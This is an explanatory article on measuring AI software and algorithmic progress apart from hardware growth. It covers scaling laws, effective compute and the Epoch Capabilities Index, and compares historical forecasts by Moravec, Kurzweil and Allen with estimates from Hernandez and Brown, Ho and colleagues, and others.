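# Algorithmic progress in AI as its own growth curve, and whether it will reach human level

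## How AI software progress is separated from hardware progress

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement that comes from better ways of building AI systems rather than from more computing power. A developer who finds a better network design, cleans up the training text or changes the training procedure can reach the same performance with fewer calculations, or higher performance with the same number. Researchers measure these savings and plot them over time, which gives a growth curve separate from the better-known one for chips and data centres. Forecasts of when AI will match human ability depend heavily on how steep this curve is and on whether it can keep rising if computing power stops growing.

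AI systems have improved because chips give more computation per dollar, companies spend more on chips, and software makes better use of each computation. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows chip performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023 and the cost of a training run growing 3.5× a year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 5.2× a year, close to the 5× a year at which the computation used to train frontier language models (the most capable of their time) has grown since 2020. The match is rough because the periods differ, but it shows why cheaper chips and bigger budgets belong together, since both increase the computation per model. Software progress is the part of the improvement that neither explains.

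Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running collection of research, uses "software progress" to mean improvements to algorithms, data quality and training techniques that let a model reach the same capabilities with less computation. Much of the literature calls all of this "algorithmic progress", although strictly that phrase covers only better training algorithms and architectures (the internal designs of the networks), not better data. Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives two examples of software progress. One is the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

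### Measuring computation and performance

The natural unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. A rule of thumb for standard language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

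Performance has no such unit, so researchers use substitutes such as pretraining loss. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. To find the loss, a tester gives the model text it has not seen, notes the probability p that the model assigned to each token that came next, and averages −ln p. If p is always 1/8, the loss is ln 8, about 2.08. The model is then as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and its perplexity is 8. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two as equivalent measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the same quantity as a model's ability to compress text, because the better a model predicts a passage, the fewer bits it takes to store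 it.

A model's score depends partly on the test text. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on the same set of its own code, which it had held out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Those 13 scores can therefore be compared with each other. Comparing them with scores for another company's models is harder because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the score (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

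Loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this regularity. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from this one:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N and D are parameters and tokens as before, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remaining terms are penalties for having a finite model and finite data. Each tenfold increase in N or D cuts its penalty by the same proportion as the previous one, which is why graphs of this kind show training compute on a logarithmic scale.

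Pretraining loss does not measure improvements made after pretraining, which can be very large. In post-training, developers use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, to teach it to reason, write code, use tools and follow instructions. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI's held-out set is small, but nearly all users could tell the two models apart.

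A capability index captures the results of both stages. It combines benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with scores. By Epoch AI's reckoning a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years: the best models come so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore joined 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that had taken several of them as links. Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles one from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is

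expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope describes how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, the same models should score 39% and 59%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 in September 2026.

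### The efficiency gain and effective compute

Put training compute on the horizontal axis of a graph and performance on the vertical axis, and the models that one generation of software can produce form a rising line. Better software moves the line to the left, because every level of performance now takes less compute. The size of the shift, as a factor, is the compute efficiency gain:

compute efficiency gain = compute needed with the old software ÷ compute needed with the new software, at equal performance

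In an early measurement that Ho and colleagues review, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had come to take 44 times less compute. They could compare compute directly because the new software only had to match an existing model. When a new model sets a record, no older model matches it, so researchers have to use a fitted scaling law to estimate how much compute the old software would have needed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It then follows the scaling curve of the 2025 software up to the 2026 model's performance, which the curve reaches at, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. The old software would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP where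 the new software used 3 × 10²⁵, a gain of about 3.3×.

The 10²⁶ in that example is the new model's effective compute, the amount of training compute that software from a chosen base year would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

Measuring the gap between the old and new lines horizontally, in compute, avoids the need for a natural unit of performance. A model that scores 150 on the ECI is not meaningfully 15% more capable than one that scores 130, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, whereas ratios of compute, such as a third, are meaningful. This method assumes that the two lines are parallel. If better software also makes the line steeper, the gain depends on the size of the training run, and no single factor describes it.

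Suppose that in one year training compute grows 4× and software becomes 3× as efficient. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12×. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, which makes it possible to calculate each one's share of the growth. Software contributes ln 3 / ln 12, or about 44%, and compute the other 56%. Shares calculated from the raw factors would change with the length of the period. Software's share would be 3/7, or 43%, over one year and 9/25, or 36%, over two, even if both growth rates stayed the same. The logarithmic share is 44% over either period. Epoch AI uses the same method to divide the growth of training compute itself into faster chips (1.41× a year), more chips (1.69×) and longer training (1.53×), and attributes the largest share, about 40%, to the number of chips.

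Researchers report efficiency growth in different units. If efficiency grows g× a year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, and the compute needed for a fixed performance halves in the same time. Growth of g× a year equals log₁₀ g orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A halving time of m months means efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) a year, so Ho and colleagues' central estimate of roughly 8 months implies growth of 2¹·⁵, or about 2.8×, a year.

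| Growth per year | Doubling time of efficiency (halving time of compute needed) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 |
| 2.8× | 8 months | 0.45 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |

### Software as a residual

Published data on AI models include no measure of software quality, so researchers estimate a model's compute, test its performance, and credit software with whatever the compute does not explain. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) applies their textbook formula, Y = A × Kᵅ × L¹⁻ᵅ, to AI research. Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight of capital and A is productivity. Economists cannot observe A, so they measure Y, K and L and solve for it.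 RAND, the policy research organisation, calls growth in this "total factor productivity" the unexplained remainder after counting hours worked and capital. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) traces the idea to the economist Robert Solow's work of 1957 and objects that it is a black box, which does not show what the new technology did.

Ho and colleagues replace model size N and data quantity D in the scaling law with effective quantities that grow over time, N × exp(at) and D × exp(bt), where t is the number of years since a base year. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6ND × exp((a + b)t), which is training compute times an efficiency gain. In a dataset of about 230 models, the constants a and b capture whatever made later models better than their size and quantity of data would predict, without isolating the effect of any particular invention.

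Estimates of software progress can include much besides better algorithms. Ho and colleagues cannot tell whether a gain came from an algorithm that learns more from the same text or from cleaner text, and they allow that researchers may have moved to more favourable ways of testing over the years. Errors about hardware also distort the estimates. An analyst who underestimates a new model's compute by half will overestimate its efficiency gain by a factor of two. Distillation, the training of a small model on the output of a larger one, has a similar effect. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the contribution of the compute used to train the larger model appears as a software gain. Epoch AI's guide adds that such a gain does not necessarily help anyone build a model more capable than the larger one.

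A residual also does not show what would have happened if compute had not grown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls compute and algorithms "tightly coupled" forces, and Ho and colleagues found it hard to separate the two because developers have tended to introduce better methods and larger models at the same time. The 44% in the example above correctly divides one year's growth, but it is not evidence that a company with a fixed stock of chips would have achieved the same 3×.

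### Prices and test scores

The price of using a model is often used to measure software progress, but it is a poor measure because other factors also affect it. Suppose the price of an answer of fixed quality falls tenfold. Part of the fall may come from chips that give 1.5× as much computation per dollar, and part from a seller accepting a thinner margin. Some of the rest comes from software that runs models more efficiently, which doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. The price can even fall without any software progress. In the scaling law above, a developer can reach the same loss with fewer parameters and more training text. The smaller model is cheaper to run, but it takes more compute to train when N and D are away from the balance that minimizes training compute.

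Rising benchmark scores also mix hardware and software progress. A new model may score higher because its developer bought more chips, trained it for longer, found a better method, or prepared it for that particular test. Combining many benchmarks into an index, such as Epoch AI's ECI, reduces the noise but does not separate these causes. Epoch AI fits the ECI to test scores alone, with no data on compute, dates or developers. Estimating software progress from the index also requires an estimate of each model's training compute, to calculate how much less compute later models needed for the same score. Developers often do not publish their training compute, and there is very little public data on post-training.

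## The idea that hardware comes first and software follows

Forecasters gave dates for human-level AI long before anyone had estimated a rate of software progress. They usually based the dates on hardware trends, because they could plot the price of calculation back to about 1900, and they expected the software to follow. The best-known versions of this argument come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had different reasons for expecting the software to follow.

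### Moravec: programs wait for machines

Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. His first evidence comes from robot vision. A computer running at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) could track a white line on a mottled background. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs do, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Moravec expected that finding solid objects in clutter would require 10,000 MIPS, since programs on 10-MIPS machines could already do it in about an hour.

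Faster machines also changed how researchers made programs. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from hand-crafted code. At around 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable parameters that learning from examples set them better than overworked programmers could. Software for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, but about a decade later the best programs learned everything from data. On this account, a fast enough machine can learn through training some of what programmers would otherwise have to work out.

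Computers had become enormously faster since 1960 and still showed little intelligence. Moravec answered this objection by arguing that AI researchers had not been using the faster computers. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the computer running a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, because funding shrank and the field spread its money over more and cheaper computers. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec wrote that ideas long dismissed as fruitless were suddenly producing results. Programs began to recognise speech, translate and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

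Computer chess is the article's closest thing to a controlled comparison. Chess was prestigious enough for manufacturers to lend their largest machines to it throughout the lean decades, and chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, careful scoring of positions, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. The comparison is only suggestive, because chess rewards brute search more than most tasks do and, by Moravec's own account, its prestige attracted talented programmers as well as computers. The vision examples have a similar weakness, because they show what programmers achieved at each computer speed rather than the most that was possible.

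Moravec used the retina to estimate that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, and he expected their successors to pass it in a decade. But he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people could do the work inexpensively. Human-like machines would make economic sense only when the necessary hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. He expected machines to take longest to match people at walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, perhaps another half century.

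### Kurzweil: software from the brain

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, supplied a theory of the hardware trend. Technology improves exponentially, he argued, because each generation of tools helps engineers to build the next. A single technology such as the vacuum tube follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, but a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. In his simplified model V is computing power per dollar and W is knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

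V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows, then dW/dt = c₂NV, and the growth rate rises over time. Kurzweil saw this in the historical data, where the doubling time of computing power per dollar fell from three years in the early twentieth century to about one year by 2001.

No term in these equations represents software. W is knowledge about building machines, and V counts calculations regardless of what they are for. Kurzweil recognized this, calling brain-scale hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan it in fine detail, work out what each region computes and use the same methods in machines. He thought this was manageable because the brain's design has to fit in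 the genome, which he estimated at about 100 million bytes with redundancy removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. He also had a working example in Lloyd Watts's model of the brain's auditory pathways, which located and identified sounds in real time.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) turned this idea into a timetable with separate dates for hardware and software. It ends with the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

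| Milestone | Moravec, 1998 | Kurzweil, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-scale hardware in supercomputers | by about 2008 | by 2010 |
| Brain-scale hardware in personal computers | in the 2020s | by 2020 |
| Software models of human intelligence | no separate date | by the mid-2020s |
| Human-level performance | on all skills, by about 2048 | Turing test passed by 2029 |

In Kurzweil's timetable, the software comes about fifteen years after the first sufficient hardware and five years after cheap hardware. He gives little support for these intervals. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces them to growth in brain science. Scanner resolution and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year, and working models followed soon after the data. The group objects that Kurzweil never compares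 this growth with hardware progress or converts it into years of remaining work. The objection is sound, because scanner resolution is an input to understanding, and doubling it need not double what anyone understands. In 2005 Kurzweil counted models of a couple of dozen brain regions out of several hundred, but he gave no growth rate for that count.

Elsewhere in the book he does measure software progress, in answer to critics who thought software was hardly improving. Based only on his impressions of his own projects over forty years of programming, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. By his account, three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more twenty-five years earlier. That is a drop from at least 12 person-years to roughly one, not far from the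 18-fold gain that a six-year doubling time implies.

His figures for algorithms are firmer. Between 1945 and 1985, mathematicians cut the number of operations needed to solve a standard type of differential equation by a factor of 300,000, an improvement of 38% a year that was independent of hardware. Chess offers evidence against Moravec's emphasis on speed. In 2002 the program Deep Fritz, running on eight personal computers, performed as well as Deep Blue, the IBM machine with specialised chips that had beaten Kasparov five years earlier. Kurzweil attributes this to better pattern recognition.

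Even so, he wrote that he was not relying on continued gains in software efficiency, since he could count on hardware. He found hardware progress "remarkably consistent and predictable" and software progress less so, because a single new algorithm can improve performance as much as years of faster chips, and nobody knows when it will come. The 2029 date therefore depends on forecasts about chips and neuroscience, not on an exponential curve for algorithms.

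### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen criticized the software half of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article he wrote with Mark Greaves for *MIT Technology Review*. The singularity is Kurzweil's name for a period around 2045 when machine intelligence would advance too fast for unaided people to follow. Allen argued that running existing software on faster computers would not bring it about. It would also require much more capable software, and he saw no law that made software improve exponentially.

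AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines Allen's case by considering three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that neuroscience had barely begun to explain cognition and that it advanced irregularly, through unexpected discoveries. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a scan is useless to someone who does not know how the scanned parts behave. He was no more hopeful about building from scratch, since AI research seemed far from the goal and did not appear to be improving exponentially. He also expected a "complexity brake" to slow both brain science and AI research, because the more researchers learn about intelligence, the more complicated it turns out to be.

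Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), complaining that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book, which Kurzweil had written partly to rebut the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". The book does contain an answer to the complexity brake. A mature brain holds a vast amount of detail, but most of it comes from learning and from repeated, partly random wiring, and the genome that starts the process holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of design information. This answers part of Allen's point. A compact genome is evidence that the brain's design has a short description, though finding that description could still be very hard.

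Neither Allen nor Kurzweil could say how fast the relevant software was improving. AI Impacts notes that Allen's claims are only qualitative, so even a reader who accepts that progress is slow and the distance long cannot infer that AI will miss a particular date. The same problem applies to Kurzweil's confidence that AI would arrive on time. Both also expected progress in AI to depend more on understanding the brain than it did. Developers built the language models of the 2020s by training networks on text, without first working out how the brain produces language. Measurement can settle Allen's remaining claim, that AI research itself was not improving exponentially.

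### Early measurements of algorithms

Kurzweil's reply to Allen also quoted a measurement from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's council of science and technology advisers. The example, from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning problem solved with linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest production schedule for a factory. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

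That means algorithms doubled in speed about once a year over fifteen years, while processors gained about 58% a year. On a logarithmic scale, which divides growth fairly between its causes, algorithms contributed 61% of the improvement. The example disproves the idea that software never keeps up with hardware. But it covers a single problem outside AI, from a field that people cite because it improved so much.

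Grace (2013) looked for a more general answer in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. She gathered performance records from six fields and, where she could, subtracted the likely effect of better hardware. The games in the table below are one of those fields.

| Field | Progress found | Software's part |
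|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true/false values that make a logical formula true) | Solvers improved 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Not divided, but each solver ran on fixed hardware |
| Chess | About 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, over four decades | About half, from very noisy estimates |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year, over three decades | About half |
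| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, over two decades | Unclear, as computing power grew 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulation | Large speedups in several kinds of simulation | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (linear programming in which some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some algorithms doubled in speed each year | All of it, as the tests used modern hardware throughout |
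| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, faster in some vision tasks | Not separated |

Grace concluded that algorithms had gained roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware, which is a third to a half of total progress. Improvement was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year, without the sudden leaps that Kurzweil's remarks about single algorithms might suggest. Rates varied widely between problems. Satisfiability solvers improve by 5–15% a year, so they take between 5 and 14 years to double in speed, while the best programs for mixed integer programming took one year.

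She gives reasons to think the figures overstate algorithmic progress. The physics and integer-programming cases attracted attention because they had improved, and retrospective surveys of satisfiability solvers show much faster progress than the competitions, whose organisers chose the problems in advance. People also work hardest on what they can measure, so speed and accuracy may improve faster than usefulness. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her range "with low confidence" and adds that progress in machine learning had sped up since she wrote.

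She also warns about the word "exponential". If programmers keep doubling the speed of a chess program, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its Elo rating rises linearly, though both measure the same progress. A percentage score can even make progress seem to slow while the gains become more valuable. For example, one more point of accuracy arguably adds more to a translation program that is 90% accurate than to one that is 30% accurate. Whether software improves exponentially therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure it.

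The broadest survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT, used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a group of methods for the same problem. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while about 14% had improved so much that they transformed what people could compute. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of families had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware. Rates of progress varied so widely that an average across computer science is a poor guide to the rate in AI.

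A better algorithm often saves a larger proportion of the work on a larger problem. One example is the fast Fourier transform of 1965, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The direct method needs about n² multiplications for n data points, while the fast method needs about (n/2) log₂ n, which is fewer by a factor of 2n / log₂ n. That factor is about 200 for 1,024 points, the figure Kurzweil quotes, and about 105,000 for 1,048,576 points. Only people whose computers can handle the larger problem get the larger saving from the same algorithm.

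### Three meanings of "software lags hardware"

These authors discussed more than one kind of lag. One claim is that software improves more slowly than hardware, and the early evidence for it is mixed. Algorithms improved more than processors in Grötschel's example, about as much as hardware in chess and Go, and slowly in the satisfiability competitions. Kurzweil's six-year doubling time suggests much slower software progress than any of the game results, but it measures how quickly people write programs. Grace measured how well the finished programs perform, which is much closer to the compute efficiency gain used for AI models.

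A different claim is that human-level software will arrive after sufficient hardware exists. This claim about timing is compatible with any growth rate, since software could improve faster than hardware and still arrive later if it had further to go. But how much hardware is sufficient depends on the software, because better programs need less computation for the same task. Moravec assumed "very efficient programs" that reproduce the work of whole groups of neurons when he estimated that 100 million MIPS would be enough, but it would not have been enough with the programs of 1998.

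The remaining claim is causal, that good ideas in software pay off only once hardware has grown. Moravec's image of sprouting seeds is the classic statement of it, and the Fourier transform shows one way it can happen. Software can lag hardware in this way and still improve very quickly. Researchers might record large efficiency gains every year while most of those gains depended on ever larger computers, and the gains would then shrink if the computers stopped growing. Of the three claims, this one most threatens a forecast based on software alone, and comparing past growth rates cannot test it.

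### The argument from software alone

Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated hardware and expected software to follow. Once researchers had begun to measure software progress in AI, it became possible to extrapolate the software directly. Stated as premises, the argument runs:

1. Software progress in AI is a measurable quantity, distinct from growth in compute.
2. It grows exponentially and will continue to do so.
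3. It can continue without matching growth in compute.
4. Human level is a finite point on the curve.

Therefore software will reach human level, at a roughly predictable date.

The two earlier forecasters, Moravec and Kurzweil, would each have rejected part of this argument. Moravec explained the stagnant decades by saying that ideas had waited for faster machines, which conflicts with premise 3. Kurzweil thought software progress was too irregular to plan on, which counts against the claim that the date is predictable. Premise 3 is essential to the argument that AI would keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. It is not needed if companies keep buying more chips every year, because software and compute can then reach human level together even if neither could alone.

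The date comes from a short calculation. If software becomes g times as efficient each year, and human level requires it to be G times as efficient as it is now, the wait in years is

t = ln G / ln g

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 1,000 and g is 3. The wait is then 6.3 years. If the true requirement is ten times larger, the wait grows only to 8.4 years. Kurzweil made the same observation about hardware, that an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move his dates by relatively few years. This insensitivity is a large part of the appeal of exponential forecasts, since it lets people name a decade without defining human level precisely.

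The forecast is much more sensitive to premise 2. Suppose software triples in efficiency in the first year, as before, but each year's gain, measured in logarithms, is 20% smaller than the last. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 2.4 in the second year and 2.0 in the third. It keeps improving, but the total gain approaches a limit of 3⁵, or 243, so software alone never reaches the required factor of 1,000. With only two or three years of noisy data, an analyst could easily mistake this curve for a steady exponential.

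## How fast the software curve rises

Premise 1 of the argument from software alone is that software progress in AI is measurable and distinct from growth in compute. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by repeating old results with newer methods, fitting equations to hundreds of language models, and tracking how much training compute is needed to reach a given benchmark score. For language models, most of their central estimates of the compute efficiency gain fall between about 3× and 60× a year. The range is wide partly because of ordinary uncertainty and partly because the estimates measure different things.

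### Repeating an old result

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and count how much compute newer software needs to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the image classifier that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each matched that accuracy. They calculated the training compute for each network by multiplying the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through that set.

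EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Since 44 is about 2⁵·⁴⁶, the compute needed had halved nearly five and a half times in seven years:

halving time = 84 months ÷ 5.46 ≈ 15 months

Hernandez and Brown estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, gives only about 1.4× a year, or 11× over seven years.

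The savings came partly from faster learning and partly from using less compute for each pass through the pictures. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, used more than twice as much compute per pass but needed 11 times fewer passes, for a net gain of 4.3×. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, and each pass used half as much compute.

Even this direct count depends on choices about training. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had ended there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also made the newer networks' adjustments shrink more smoothly during training, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful effect on final accuracy.

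The rate varies by task. Matching ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier, took 10 times less compute after four years, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. In machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. OpenAI cut the compute for its system that played the video game *Dota 2* fivefold in two months, but one team's improvement to its own work is weak evidence about a whole field.

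All these figures leave out the progress that first made a result possible, because measurement starts only when some model reaches the chosen level. Hernandez and Brown suspected that this omitted progress was larger than the measured part. They guessed that an older game-playing method, scaled up, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to match AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Nobody ran that experiment, so the guess shows only that a fixed threshold can understate progress.

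### Fitting one equation to many models

Language models gave researchers far more data than a handful of image classifiers. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 of them, scored on two sets of Wikipedia text and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. About 231 had all the necessary details. With the effective quantities N × exp(at) and D × exp(bt) in place of model size and data, the scaling law becomes

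L = E + (A/Nᵅ) × exp(−αat) + (B/Dᵝ) × exp(−βbt)

The two penalties now shrink as the year t increases, even if N and D stay the same. The exponents α and β describe how much a larger model or more text lowers the loss, while the products αa and βb describe how fast the loss falls over time. Dividing each product by its exponent gives a and b. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

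The preferred version of the equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5–14.3), or a gain of about 2.7× a year (1.8×–6.3×). Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, so the central estimate hardly depends on the exact form of the equation, although the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months.

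Accurate predictions of loss do not guarantee the right split between compute and software, since the two grew together. Parker Whitfill of MIT also found a bug in the code. According to Epoch AI's guide to software progress, the bug made little difference to the numbers, but a recalculation on updated data widened the interval to 1.5× to 64× a year, while the central estimate stayed at about 3×. The new interval corresponds to halving times of two to 20 months.

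Other estimates are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 8-month halving time alongside a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, Amodei gave an informal opinion, and Gundlach and colleagues studied what it costs to use a model after training.

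### From benchmark scores to compute

The loss-based estimate stops in 2023 and ignores post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round both limits by using the capability index described earlier. To estimate software progress, the researchers added training compute and assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

In the equation C = k × ln F + b, C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb over a year, ln F can fall by Δb/k without changing C. The compute needed for the same capability therefore shrinks by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

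To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in software. They used three generations of Llama, a series of models from Meta, because each generation included four models of different sizes built with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The annual gain is

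exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 6

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Ten times more compute adds 0.39 units (0.168 × ln 10). A year of software progress added about 0.30 units, as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20×. A lower k raises the estimated gain in two ways. Compute explains less of the improvement, so software must explain more, and each unit of that improvement is equivalent to more compute. Across the three generations, the possible gains ranged from 1× to 50× a year. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

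They also tried several other methods. Estimating k from every model with known compute gave a gain of 2.7× a year for the most capable models. This is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better software, and the calculation attributes some of the gains from software to compute. A regression that estimated the effects of compute and time together gave 20× a year. Much the same data can produce a slow rate or a very fast one, depending on how the analyst separates the effects of compute and software, which rose together.

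The most capable model may also not be the most efficient. A company can build it by spending heavily on compute, even if its software is no better than its rivals'. When the researchers followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the gain rose to 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×.

Their most direct method, which didn't use k, was to group models of similar capability and measure how fast the smallest amount of compute in each group fell. The median was about 10× a year, but individual groups ranged from 2× to 400×. GPT-5 shows how very high estimates can arise. It came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million, over a year. But the difference in compute came from the two companies already having different software,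 rather than from a fivefold improvement between the two releases.

### The speed of catching up

The fastest published estimate comes from applying this direct method to newer models. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took capability scores from the Intelligence Index, a ten-benchmark average compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, plotted their compute against their release dates, and fitted a line.

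The median line fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted more fell 57-fold a year, which is the source of the 60× in the title. At these rates, the compute needed halves every three months and every two months, respectively.

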